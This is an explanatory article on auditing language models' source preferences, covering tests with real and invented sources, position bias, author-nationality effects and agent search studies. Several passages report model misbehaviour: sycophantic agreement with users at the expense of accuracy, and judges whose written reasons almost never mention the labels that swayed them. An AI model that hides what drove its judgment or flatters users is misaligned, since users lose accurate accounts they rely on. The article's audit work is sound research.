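# Auditing and Editing Source Preferences in Language Models

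## What is a source preference, and when is it a fault?

A source preference is a tendency to select or believe information because of where it appears to come from. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI search tools, show such preferences among newspapers, journals, shops and people. These preferences matter because the models now select the news stories, papers and products that many people see.

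Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, measured a source preference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that reads images as well as text. They showed it screenshots of news articles on neutral subjects such as transport and public health, changing the name at the top of the page but not the text of the article, and each time asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" The average score was +5.80 with the name Reuters and −0.66 with The Sun, a British tabloid. These scores are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of Yes to the probability of No. A score of +5.80 means Yes is about 330 times as probable as No, and −0.66 means No is about twice as probable as Yes. The tabloid names also appeared on a tabloid-style page, but that styling without any name changed the score by only about one unit.

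But the question was about the outlet, not whether the story was true, and plenty of human readers would answer it the same way. The case shows that a preference exists, but not whether anything is wrong with it.

A source is the outlet, site, institution, person or system that information comes from, or appears to come from. A source label is the text or image that identifies this origin, such as a name, a web address or a logo. A file name can also act as a source label. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three current commercial models grade identical documents under names like "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_ChatGPT", and the grades changed with the file name. Content evidence is anything in the item itself, apart from its label, that bears on its truth or quality. A model has a source preference if the label affects its choice or belief when the content is equal.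 An override occurs when the label decides the outcome against the content evidence.

"Preference" here means a regularity in a model's outputs. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured such regularities in 13 open models. They suppose that the models learned human habits of trust from their training text, and they do not treat the models as beings with preferences of their own.

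### Three effects that look similar

A model has position bias when its output depends on the order in which items appear. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this by moving the correct answer to exam questions through all four answer slots and recording the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The gap reached 56.9 percentage points in one set-up for the very small Qwen3-1.7B, and stayed between 2.2 and 8.1 points in English for GPT-5.2. Models that reason at length before answering showed almost no position bias.

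Order still affects models' comparisons of quality, even though the exam results suggest the problem is fading. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports on models that picked the better of two summaries, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position both times, and so reversed its verdict, in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. The task probably explains much of the difference from the exam results, since an exam question has a right answer and two decent summaries may not have a clear winner. Because order can affect the choice, an experimenter who always put Reuters first would measure the combined effect of order and label. Schuster and colleagues avoid this by presenting every pair in both orders.

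Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, define sycophancy as a tendency to affirm the user's stated beliefs too readily, often at the expense of accuracy. The pressure comes from the user, whereas in a source preference it comes from a third party. Researchers disagree on how deep this difference goes. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models go along with a user's wrong opinion whatever expertise the user claims, and that "I believe" draws more agreement than "They believe". *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues instead that deference to users is one instance of a general readiness to adopt claims in the prompt. In its experiments, models deferred more to sources described as more reliable, and when a reliable source contradicted the user, they more often sided with the source.

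The two results may well both be right, because one concerns the expertise users claim for themselves and the other concerns how reliable someone else is said to be. Either way, a clean test of source preference keeps the user's own opinion out of the prompt.

Search researchers use a similar term, "source bias", for a different effect, in which retrieval systems rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. The systems respond to differences in wording, not to a label. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, traced the effect to training. On their scale, where positive values favour human text, the open retrieval model Contriever scored +19.9 on a set of scientific passages before the usual fine-tuning on search queries and −25.5 after it. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer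 LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests that retrievers learn to use surface features of a text as a shortcut because those features correlate with relevance in the training data. In Popov's first experiment, by contrast, a human wrote every word and only the file name pointed to a machine.

### Why some preference is reasonable

People judge information by its source too. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students identical articles attributed to either trusted or distrusted sources. For example, an article on atomic submarines was attributed to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The net share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones, although a quiz showed that students had learned the facts about equally well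 from both. Four weeks later, the gap in opinion had disappeared. Hovland and Weiss thought that the students no longer spontaneously connected the content with its source.

Were the students wrong to discount Pravda? Some arithmetic helps. Suppose that one outlet is usually right, with nine true reports for every false one (odds of 9 to 1), and that another is barely reliable, at 3 to 2. Both carry the same report, and it has red flags: anonymous informants, no documents, a breathless tone. Suppose also that such flags are four times as common in false reports as in true ones. Under Bayes's rule, a reader multiplies the odds from the source by the weight of the content:

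odds after reading = odds from the source × (probability of such content if true ÷ probability if false)

For the better outlet, this gives odds of 9 × 1/4 = 9/4, or a probability of 9/13, about 69%. For the weaker one, it gives odds of 3/2 × 1/4 = 3/8, or a probability of 3/11, about 27%. A careful reader therefore believes the report when it comes from the better outlet and doubts an identical report from the weaker one.

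The next table repeats the sum for other strengths of content evidence.

| Content evidence (factor) | Outlet at 9 to 1 | Outlet at 3 to 2 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative (1) | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Red flags (1/4) | 69% | 27% | 42 |
| Near-disproof (1/1000) | 0.9% | 0.15% | 0.7 |
| Near-proof (1000) | 99.99% | 99.93% | 0.06 |

The label changes the probability most when the content is ambiguous, and hardly at all when an official record flatly contradicts the report. But it multiplies the odds by six in every row, which is a constant gap of about 1.8 in log-odds. The rule therefore prescribes a log-odds gap between two labels that stays fixed as the content changes, so such a gap is not a sign of a fault.

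The gap between Reuters and The Sun in the opening case is about 6.5 units, a factor of roughly 640. A gap that large would be hard to defend as a rating of whether a mundane story about a railway is true, but it is less clearly excessive as a rating of the outlet. Liao and Cao also found that the spread of scores depended heavily on how they worded the question.

The arithmetic also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the red flags mean the same thing at both outlets, which may not be true if one has strict rules about anonymous informants and the other has none. The second is that each outlet's general record applies to this kind of story.

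On some questions, the label adds no relevant information. Popov asked models to mark quality of writing out of ten and showed them all the writing to be marked. File names still shifted the marks, typically by 0.1 to 0.2 points on average. For one book extract, Claude Sonnet 5.5's average marks differed by as much as 0.85 points between file names.

### Four ways a preference can be faulty

Letting a source label override the content is a fault when the content is decisive. In the second row of the table, a careful reader rightly lets the label override the content and accepts a flagged report from the better outlet. In the third row, doing so would be a blunder. Real cases tend to fall between these two. Liao and Cao found that articles with red flags under a trusted name still scored +1.58, with Yes nearly five times as probable as No, and they treat this as a failure. But the flagged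 articles contained the same facts as the clean ones and differed in attribution and tone. Those differences are reasons for suspicion but don't show that the articles are false, so whether the result is a failure depends on how much weight one thinks such signs deserve.

A model can also be wrong about a particular source while its general ordering is sound. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranked the Daily Mail (+1.48) above the Daily Mirror (+1.06), whereas Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, ranks them the other way round. Showing such a fault requires an outside standard, and those standards are themselves disputed. Liao and Cao use the website's ratings as one professional standard and don't claim they are the truth about any outlet.

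Whether a source preference is a fault also depends on context. A medical journal deserves deference on medicine but little on computer vision, and models' preferences often reflect this. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that the New England Journal of Medicine won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were medical and 19% when they were about computer vision. They also found lapses, such as Symmetry, a physics and mathematics journal, ranking above a specialist machine translation conference for papers in computational linguistics. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested broadly ranked government bodies first, newspapers next, and private individuals and social media accounts last. This is a sensible default, but it goes wrong when the individual was at the scene and the government body was not. Schuster and colleagues also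 point out that marginalised people can be more credible than the institutional account.

The last kind of fault is failing to disclose a preference, which can happen even when the preference is accurate. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models, by now a few generations old, choose the better of two answers and give a reason. The answers bore invented labels such as "expert", "human", "LLM" or "unknown". The models favoured human labels over machine ones, and on factual questions expert labels over plain human ones. The share of their written reasons that mentioned the labels was typically zero and rarely above 2%. A user who read those reasons would think the models had judged on quality alone, and would not know to discount the label or ask for a different rule.

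Researchers disagree about how far to judge these preferences. Khan and colleagues say they describe them "descriptively, but not normatively", noting that a preference might help users reach good sources or might hinder unbiased discovery. Liao and Cao call most of the prior they measured warranted, so they do not propose to remove it. Schuster and colleagues hold that institutional trust is generally good, but caution that lobbies can capture institutions and that no ranking of sources is right in every context.

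The Bayesian example supports Liao and Cao on the narrow point that, if two reports are otherwise equal, it is correct to pick the one from the more reliable outlet. It does not address Khan and colleagues' worry about entire markets, where many models with similar rankings could keep rewarding names that were already famous. Together, these choices might harm a good newcomer even if each one is defensible.

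### What happens inside the model

The measurements rest on a little machinery. A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a model that reads images turns patches of the picture into similar units. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses 3,584 of them. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 in that model. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a further step transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds its results to the vector already there:

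vector after layer *l* = vector before layer *l* + what layer *l* adds

This running sum at each position is called the residual stream. The model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes, including the residual stream.

At the last position of the prompt the model converts the final vector into a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and from the scores it computes output probabilities. The probability of Yes is e^*z*(Yes) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Since Yes and No share that denominator, it cancels when one is divided by the other:

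log-odds = ln [P(Yes) ÷ P(No)] = *z*(Yes) − *z*(No)

Log-odds can show a change even when the answer stays the same. When they fall from +5.80 to +1.58, Yes is still the more likely word. In this set-up, a newspaper's name at the top of a page can affect the answer only if information about it reaches the final token. Chen and colleagues found that a small set of attention components in the early layers carries a user's stated opinion to the final token, where it biases the answer the model then retrieves.

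How much of this an auditor can see depends on their access to the model. An auditor who has only the outputs sees the text of the answers and sometimes their probabilities. Popov used only the text, and asked for each mark 152 times per document and file name to detect small shifts in the average. Schuster and colleagues used models whose parameters anyone can download, so they could read the probabilities of the two answers. A researcher with access to a model's internals can also record the activations, copy them from one run into another, or alter them and see whether the answer changes. Liao and Cao did all of this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Outside researchers cannot do it with the three models in Popov's study, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, unless the companies that own them grant access.

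## How do controlled tests measure a source preference?

A controlled test changes only the source label on a text and records whether the model's answer changes. To find out whether a model favours Reuters over The Sun, an experimenter can take two reports of the same event, put one name on each, and ask the model which report is better. The experimenter asks again with the reports in the opposite order, then swaps the names and repeats the question in both orders.

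*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) uses this four-way design, so each item appears once with each source in each position. It also replaces any mention of the source in the item's title and text, because otherwise a story might carry one outlet's name at the top and another's in its second sentence.

A made-up example shows why all four presentations are needed. Suppose the log-odds that the model picks report A are the sum of three parts. A is slightly better written, which adds 0.4. Labeling A as Reuters adds 1.0, and labeling it as The Sun subtracts 1.0. Showing A first adds 0.9, and showing it second subtracts 0.9.

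| Name on report A | Position of A | Log-odds of picking A |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | first | 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.9 = 2.3 |
| Reuters | second | 0.4 + 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.5 |
| The Sun | first | 0.4 − 1.0 + 0.9 = 0.3 |
| The Sun | second | 0.4 − 1.0 − 0.9 = −1.5 |

Report A averages 1.4 under the Reuters name and −0.6 under The Sun's. The gap of 2.0 comes from the names alone, because both averages contain the same writing and the same mix of positions. An experimenter who ran only the first row would get 2.3, which means the model picks the Reuters report 91% of the time. More than half of that 2.3 comes from the writing and the position, but the experimenter could easily credit all of it to the name.

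This cancelling depends on the parts adding together without interacting. If a name helps one text and hurts another, the average can be near zero and hide both effects.

Position needs this much care because it can completely determine a model's choice. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked models to pick one of four meaningless codes, ZK, MP, RV and QT, and varied the order. One version of Cohere's Command model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it appeared, while Grok 3 chose the first code in all 50 of its answers. If RV had always come first, the two models would have looked almost identical. Warning the model in the prompt does not remove the bias, at least in older models. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) found that GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 remained biased even when told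 that the order and labels were random.

Models also change some answers when they get the same prompt again, so Satla and Nagaraj sent an exact repeat of each prompt. In one example, which they picked after seeing the data, GPT-4o changed 11 of its answers to 50 reasoning questions when the option letters were changed, and four when the prompt was identical. Without the repeat, all 11 changes would have looked like an effect of the letters. Comparing accuracy scores would have missed the changes, because five right answers became wrong and five wrong ones became right.

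A label may also correlate with real differences in quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) separates the two effects by varying the true author and the stated author independently. Selections labeled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 or 4.91, depending on who had really made them. Those labeled as another model's averaged 4.50 or 4.48. Changing the label therefore shifted the average by about 0.4 points, while changing the true author shifted it by at most 0.02.

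A source label's effect on one task may not carry over to another. Satla and Nagaraj found that models rated an answer 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it their own rather than another model's. But when asked to correct wrong answers, all 34 model versions in the matched comparison corrected every one under either label. The correction task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, but a shift in ratings is still weak evidence that a model will accept a false claim.

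### Real outlets, journals and shops

Khan and colleagues ran the largest of these tests with real source names. They tested twelve models on 60 news outlets split evenly between left, right and centre, a second set of 60 outlets from the United States, Europe and China, 50 research venues and 70 online shops. The models, like those in the other two main experiments below, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current products.

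The tests held content fixed more strictly in some domains than in others. For news, ChatGPT wrote pairs of short articles on the same topic, with different headlines and wording. For research, it paraphrased the same abstract twice. Only the shop test used the same product description for both options. The model being tested then played an editor choosing an article to publish, an academic choosing a paper for a seminar, or a buyer choosing a product.

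Khan and colleagues score each source by its preference percentage:

preference percentage = comparisons the source won ÷ comparisons it took part in

The test pairs each source with every other equally often, so the percentages average 50, and a wider spread means stronger preferences. If a model always followed a strict ranking of 60 outlets, its percentages would run evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of a little over 29 points, the maximum possible. When choosing between articles from the politically balanced set, GPT-4.1 Mini had a standard deviation of 18.1 points and Qwen2.5-7B had 21.1, the highest of the twelve models. These preferences are strong, but the outlet's name was far from deciding every choice.

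The shop results were much more lopsided. GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4 had spreads of 18.3 and 20.2, while the other ten models stayed at about 6 or below, and two scored exactly zero. A zero could mean that a model has no shop preference or that it always picks the first product. Each shop comes first equally often, so a model that always picks the first product chooses every shop in exactly half its comparisons. Showing both orders keeps position bias from being mistaken for a source preference, but a strong position bias can still hide one.

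To compare two rankings, Khan and colleagues use Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of sources and checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

If two models rank four outlets and agree on the order of five of the six possible pairs, tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Models with strong preferences ranked sources in similar orders, which Khan and colleagues tentatively attribute to shared web text in their training data. Later training also matters, since two of the models started from the same Llama base but were trained differently afterward, and their spreads on news were 19.0 and 4.1.

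A source's percentage is also an average over contexts, and its results can vary widely between them. The New England Journal of Medicine's percentage fell sharply outside medicine. Similarly, Best Buy, an American electronics chain, won 97% of its comparisons for electronics but 51% for groceries, so a single overall figure would describe neither case. News outlets varied less, perhaps because most of them cover a wide range of subjects.

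The form of the label also matters. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when shown the name, but in only 53% when shown the handle @apfactcheck and 51% when shown the address of the same account on X. The organisation's own web address caused no such drop. Most handles and addresses produced rankings close to those for the names, provided they looked like the names. This helps auditors, but a model that recognises an outlet by the look of its address may favour a convincing fake just as much.

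Khan and colleagues also removed the names and showed the models only credentials. For journals, they used the h5-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* articles from the past five years have at least *h* citations each. All the models favoured journals with higher values. Results for other credentials were erratic, with some models preferring news sources with more followers and others preferring those with fewer. Models also often treated "established in" a given year differently from the equivalent age in years. Both give the same information, so no view about the value of experience can justify the difference.

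### Invented sources

If a model favours the New York Times over Fox News, the cause could be a reputation for accuracy, political leaning, or something else in the training text. Khan and colleagues tested one simple explanation by counting how often outlets appeared in the same documents as the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the rankings, and Fox News had high counts but low ranks. Schuster and colleagues avoid this question by inventing the sources, the people and the facts.

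Each prompt shows two tables about a fictional person, such as Sarah Kim. The tables are identical except that one gives her date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. One table might come from the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and the other from a social media user with a random name. The model must answer A or B to indicate when she was born. The test presents all 7,440 conflicting pairs to each of the 13 models, in both orders.

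Schuster and colleagues read the probabilities of A and B directly and rescale them to add up to one. Their measure of source preference, SP, is the change that the labels produce:

SP = P(A with labels) − P(A without labels)

Suppose the registry's table comes first, as option A. Without labels, the model gives A a probability of 0.60, perhaps because it favours whichever table comes first. With labels, the probability rises to 0.72, so SP is +0.12. When the tables are reversed, the registry's date gets 0.44 without labels and 0.60 with them, so SP is +0.16. The average is +0.14, or 14 percentage points in favour of the registry. Subtracting the unlabelled probability removes any preference the model already had for that date or position.

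But SP shrinks when a model has a strong position bias. A label that adds one unit of log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, a gain of 23 percentage points. If the model gives 0.95 to whichever answer comes first, the same label adds about 3 points when the labeled answer comes first and 8 when it comes second, an average of roughly 5. Schuster and colleagues found that models with more position bias showed weaker source preferences (a rank correlation of −0.4), and they reasonably call their estimates conservative. The shrinkage also makes SP a poor way to compare how strongly two models prefer government sources.

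The order of the models' source preferences is more certain than the size of those preferences. All 13 models ranked sources consistently, so a model that preferred governments to newspapers and newspapers to individuals also preferred governments to individuals. Eleven ranked both governments and newspapers above both private people and social media users. The overall order of governments first, newspapers second, and individuals last stayed the same with new answer symbols, a reworded instruction and a prompt that drew less attention to sources.

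Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. To check that the models were not just reacting to big numbers, Schuster and colleagues labelled the numbers as article IDs instead of circulation figures, and the preference disappeared. Academic titles, gender and age had only weak effects.

Forcing a choice between A and B might create a preference, since a model can't tell which of two unsupported dates is right. Schuster and colleagues therefore added the option "Can't be answered". Without source labels, eight of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10%, and Qwen2.5-32B gave it the highest, at 59%. Adding labels changed the probability little for most models, but it fell from 59% to 46% for Qwen2.5-32B and rose from 30% to 40% for the 72-billion-parameter version. Between A and B, 11 models still ranked the sources in the same order.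 The forced choice therefore did not create the preferences, but it hid how unsure a few of the models were.

Repetition did far more damage to the hierarchy. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media claims in three ways:

| How the social media claim appears | Average shift in SP |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 33.9 points |
| Two users, named together on one table | 6.2 points |
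| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 points |

The models responded to the number of copies. Showing one user's table twice was enough to reverse the preference for the government in every model. A shift towards the users could be sound reasoning, since two independent sources deserve more weight than one. But in that case the second row should look like the first, because the same two people support the claim.

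The reversal is less surprising given how small the original preference could be. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that Schuster and colleagues later retrained to resist repetition, having any named source mattered much more than having an official one. The government's advantage was 29.6 points over a table marked "No source available" but only 3.4 points over a social media user.

Invented sources make the test easier to control. The model has never read about Silverbine Heights, so it cannot favour a date from memory, and using hundreds of interchangeable names keeps one odd name from skewing the result. The researchers also checked that the conflicting values were equally plausible. Without labels, models chose the altered value between 49% and 54% of the time. The models recognised nearly every invented name as the right type of source.

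Tests with invented names can only measure preferences between types of source, such as newspapers over individuals, because an invented newspaper has no record of errors, no speciality and no politics. Particular names can reverse the general order, as Schuster and colleagues acknowledge, citing the Yale students who trusted Oppenheimer over Pravda. To check whether a model's trust in the Daily Mail is justified, an auditor needs to use the real name, with all its associations.

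### When the author does not fit the text

A label can also clash with the opinion a text expresses. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had models judge opinions attributed to different authors, some of whom seemed unlikely to hold them. The figures here come from their May 2025 preprint, and the study appeared in *Science Advances* that November.

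They had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 contentious topics, each giving what the model considered the right position. The same four models then rated their agreement with every statement from 0 to 1. The rating prompt either named no author or added a phrase such as "written by a person from China". There were ten versions, including people of three nationalities, an unspecified person and several AI models, for 192,000 ratings in all. Because the model sees one text at a time, position bias cannot arise. The measure is again a subtraction:

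bias = average agreement with the stated author − average agreement with no author

With no author, average agreement was above 90% across the models, whichever of them had written the statement. A Chinese author lowered it in all four. The largest overall drop, 6.2 points, was in DeepSeek Reasoner, which is itself Chinese. On international politics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24.4 points, Grok 2's by 14.2 and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's drop of 4.5 was not statistically significant. (UZH's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's press release, gives a reduction of "up to 75 percent" on topics such as Taiwan, far above the preprint's average for international politics.)

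Individual cases were more extreme. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty a score of 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that the statement conflicted with the One-China principle, which a Chinese author could be expected to support. Grok 2's score for a defence of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American.

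Germani and Spitale think the models infer what someone from the author's country would believe and mark a statement down for departing from it, rather than simply marking down Chinese authors. The healthcare case and the results on the war in Gaza support this explanation. On Gaza, attributing a statement to a Chinese author raised DeepSeek's agreement slightly, by 1.2 points, while attributing it to an American author lowered it. They also say the effect may come from developers' training on sensitive topics.

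However, their material cannot fully separate a mismatch from a prejudice. Models wrote all the statements, and even DeepSeek's often departed from Chinese policy, so few were likely to match what a model expects a Chinese author to say. A better test would add statements that echo Beijing's position. Attributing these to a Chinese author should raise agreement if mismatch is the cause, whereas a general prejudice would still lower it.

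Under either explanation, the drop is hard to defend, because the model was asked how much it agreed with the text, and an author's nationality is not evidence about whether Taiwan should be sovereign.

The choice of baseline also matters when effects are small. Three of the four models gave their highest ratings when the prompt named no author, and even naming "a person" lowered ratings by a fraction of a point. In those three models, naming an AI author lowered ratings by only 0.3 to 0.9 points compared with naming no author, and part of that drop may come from mentioning an author at all. An experimenter who wants to measure the effect of a particular author should therefore compare it with a neutral author as well as with no author.

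### Asking a model directly

A quicker method is to ask the model which source it rates higher. The answer is a stated preference, whereas the experiments above infer a revealed preference from how a model handles the content. Liao and Cao's scores for Reuters and The Sun were closer to stated preferences because their question was about the outlet.

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, used this approach on a large scale, asking models to rate the credibility of news outlets. The version published in 2025 covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Direct ratings are easy to collect, and researchers can compare them with human judgements of the same outlets. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compare three models' ratings of 47 outlets with those of experts and of survey respondents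 from different political camps.

The method also leaves gaps. Yang and Menczer found that larger models more often declined to rate an outlet, citing too little information. A refusal does not show whether the model would choose that outlet's article over another.

Schuster and colleagues tested whether stated preferences predict behaviour. They took 15 contrasts, such as government against newspaper or older person against younger, and tested all 13 models on each, both by asking directly for a preference and by having the model resolve a conflict between facts. In 139 of the 195 comparisons (71%), asking directly produced a significantly stronger preference in the same direction. In 38 (19%), the model significantly preferred one side when asked and the other when resolving a conflict. These reversals tended to occur in models whose behaviour had been unusual, so the models agreed with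 one another more in their stated preferences than in their behaviour. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings from 0 to 1, was 0.77 for stated preferences and 0.59 for behaviour.

Khan and colleagues also found that asking models to rank sources by name exaggerates their preferences. Seven of their twelve models had spreads above 28 points, almost the maximum possible, when ranking pairs of outlets by name, but none went much above 21 when choosing between articles. The difference was most striking for Ministral 8B, whose spread for shops was 28.8 points when it ranked them by name and 0.4 when it chose between products.

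Much of this gap probably comes from the task. When a prompt contains only two names, even a weak preference can decide the answer every time. Articles and product descriptions give the model other information to respond to, and the order of the options can also affect its choice. That would explain why stated preferences are stronger, but not why some reverse. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, favoured news sources with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but favoured those with more followers when choosing articles.

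Direct questions are therefore useful for a rough first estimate of how a model ranks sources, and the broad order is usually right. They are unreliable for measuring the size of an effect, and they may get the direction wrong for any particular source. Tests of revealed preferences also have limits, since Schuster and colleagues let their models answer only with a single letter, without reasoning first. Khan and colleagues conclude that an audit should closely resemble the conditions in which people will use the model, and they partly did this themselves by using real stories from the news aggregator AllSides.

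## How is a source preference measured in real search results?

The tests described so far gave a model texts that differed, as nearly as possible, only in their labels. Real search results differ in many other ways. A listing on Booking.com and one on Expedia may describe different hotels, at different prices, and appear at different positions in the list. If an agent, meaning a model that searches and chooses on a user's behalf, picks the Booking.com listing more often, the reason may be the hotel, price or position rather than the label.

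Raw citation counts are weak evidence of a source preference. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) counted how often chatbots cited each of ten news outlets. ChatGPT and Claude often cited the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN, and rarely cited the Washington Examiner, the New York Post or Fox News. But the first three may have published more on the topics being checked, which would produce the same pattern. The counts also exclude most of Claude's and Gemini's citations, since 62.5% of Claude's and 99.4% of Gemini's went to sources outside the ten.

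In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song and colleagues try to measure the source preference that remains in real search results after accounting for differences in quality and position. They ran 12 models, including small current versions of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, on 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for academic papers. Each model acts as an agent and writes its own query, and a commercial search service returns up to ten results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. The agent can select any number of results or search again, but it cannot open any page. A result's source is the site's domain, such as walmart.com.

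### Making unlike items comparable

A separate judge model checks every result against the requirements in the request, such as "in Madrid" or "machine washable". It reads the title and extract with the web address and source names removed, so it cannot favour a site by name. Song and colleagues then pair results from the same list that come from different sources and meet exactly the same requirements, not just the same number of them. For example, a washable shirt that is too expensive does not match a cheap one that needs dry cleaning.

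To deal with position, they show the agent each list several times, moving the last item to the front each time, until every item has appeared in every place. Here is an invented list of three results:

| Run | Order shown | Agent selects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walmart, eBay, Etsy | Walmart |
| 2 | Etsy, Walmart, eBay | Walmart |
| 3 | eBay, Etsy, Walmart | eBay and Walmart |

Suppose the Walmart and eBay items meet the same requirements. When listed first, both were selected by the agent (Walmart in run 1, eBay in run 3), which counts as a tie. When they were listed second, the agent selected Walmart (run 2) but not eBay (run 1), and when they were listed third, it again selected Walmart (run 3) but not eBay (run 2). Walmart therefore has two wins and a tie.

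The rotation balances each item's position on the page, but not which of two items comes first. Walmart precedes eBay in two of the three runs above, and in a list of ten, an item that starts directly above another stays ahead of it in nine of the ten runs. If agents tend to stop after finding something good, this imbalance would favor sites that the search service usually ranks higher.

The next difficulty is that sources face different opponents. A shop that mostly meets Facebook posts will win more often than an equally attractive shop that mostly meets Amazon. Song and colleagues handle this with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of many pairings into one rating per competitor, much as chess ratings do. They use a version that allows ties. If two sources have ratings *b* and *c*, the chances of each outcome are in these proportions:

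first source wins : second source wins : tie = e^*b* : e^*c* : ν e^((*b* + *c*)/2)

The number ν (nu) sets how common ties are, and a computer finds the ratings and the ν that best fit all the comparisons. The average source has a rating of zero. A source's preference score, tau, is its chance of beating the average source minus its chance of losing to it:

tau = (e^*b* − 1) ÷ (e^*b* + 1 + ν e^(*b*/2))

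When *b* = 0.5 and ν = 1, a source's wins, losses and ties are in the ratio e^0.5 : 1 : e^0.25, or about 1.65 : 1 : 1.28. The source wins 41.9% of the time, loses 25.4% and ties 32.6%. Its score is 0.165, which means the agent selects its items about 16.5 percentage points more often than matched items from an average source.

Ties pull the score towards zero. With ν = 4 and the same rating, tau falls to about 8 points. An agent that selects nearly everything on the page, or nearly nothing, will have low scores even if its ratings are widely spread, so some of the difference in tau between models may reflect how many results they select.

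The model also assumes that one number per source is enough, whichever source it is compared with. This is only roughly true, since the correlation between predicted and actual results for pairs of sources ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, depending on the agent and the type of search.

### What the agents preferred

Song and colleagues call a source preferred if its rating is significantly above average and dispreferred if it is significantly below, after correcting for the large number of tests. They call the rest neutral, which means only that they did not detect a preference. Among the four most frequent sources in each type of search, 110 of the 144 model-source pairs were either preferred or dispreferred. The median score was +15 points for preferred sources and −18 for dispreferred ones. Most smaller sites were neutral, partly because they had fewer comparisons.

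The models largely agreed with one another:

| Site | Type of search | Range of scores across the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products | +11 to +25 |
| Target | Products | 0 to +12 |
| Booking.com | Hotels | +6 to +21 |
| Expedia | Hotels | −21 to −3 |
| Facebook | Hotels | −52 to −19 |
| arXiv | Papers | +16 to +34 |
| Medium | Papers | −26 to −5 |

Some of these preferences look sensible. arXiv hosts research papers and Medium hosts blog posts, so an agent looking for papers should favour arXiv. The contrast between Booking.com and Expedia is harder to explain that way, because both sites sell travel bookings.

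Song and colleagues tested whether these preferences lead agents to pick worse items for the user. They looked at pairs in which one item met every requirement the other met, plus one more, and counted only the cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from a dispreferred source, agents selected the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and types of search). When the sources were swapped, they selected it 2% of the time. When both sources were neutral, they selected it 19% of the time, which gives an idea of how often agents pick the worse item for other reasons.

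The 68% covers only pairs in which the agent took exactly one of the two items, so it does not mean that agents give users the worse item two-thirds of the time. It also relies on the judge's list of requirements to determine which item is better. If a Facebook post mentions the sea view, the breakfast and the pool, and a Booking.com page mentions only the first two, a user who wants to book a room might still be better served by the Booking.com page because it takes bookings.

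### Hiding and exchanging the labels

Matching alone cannot show that the label causes the preference. Booking.com's extracts might be clearer than Expedia's, in which case an agent would favour Booking.com even if the names had no effect. Song and colleagues changed only the label to isolate its effect.

In one experiment, researchers replayed the saved result lists to 11 of the models with the source hidden, removing the web addresses and replacing site names in the text with "the website". They then restored the addresses, followed by the names. Going from hidden to fully visible raised the average score of preferred sources by 5.8 points and lowered that of dispreferred sources by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models, restoring the web address alone produced more than 80% of the increase in the gap between the two groups.

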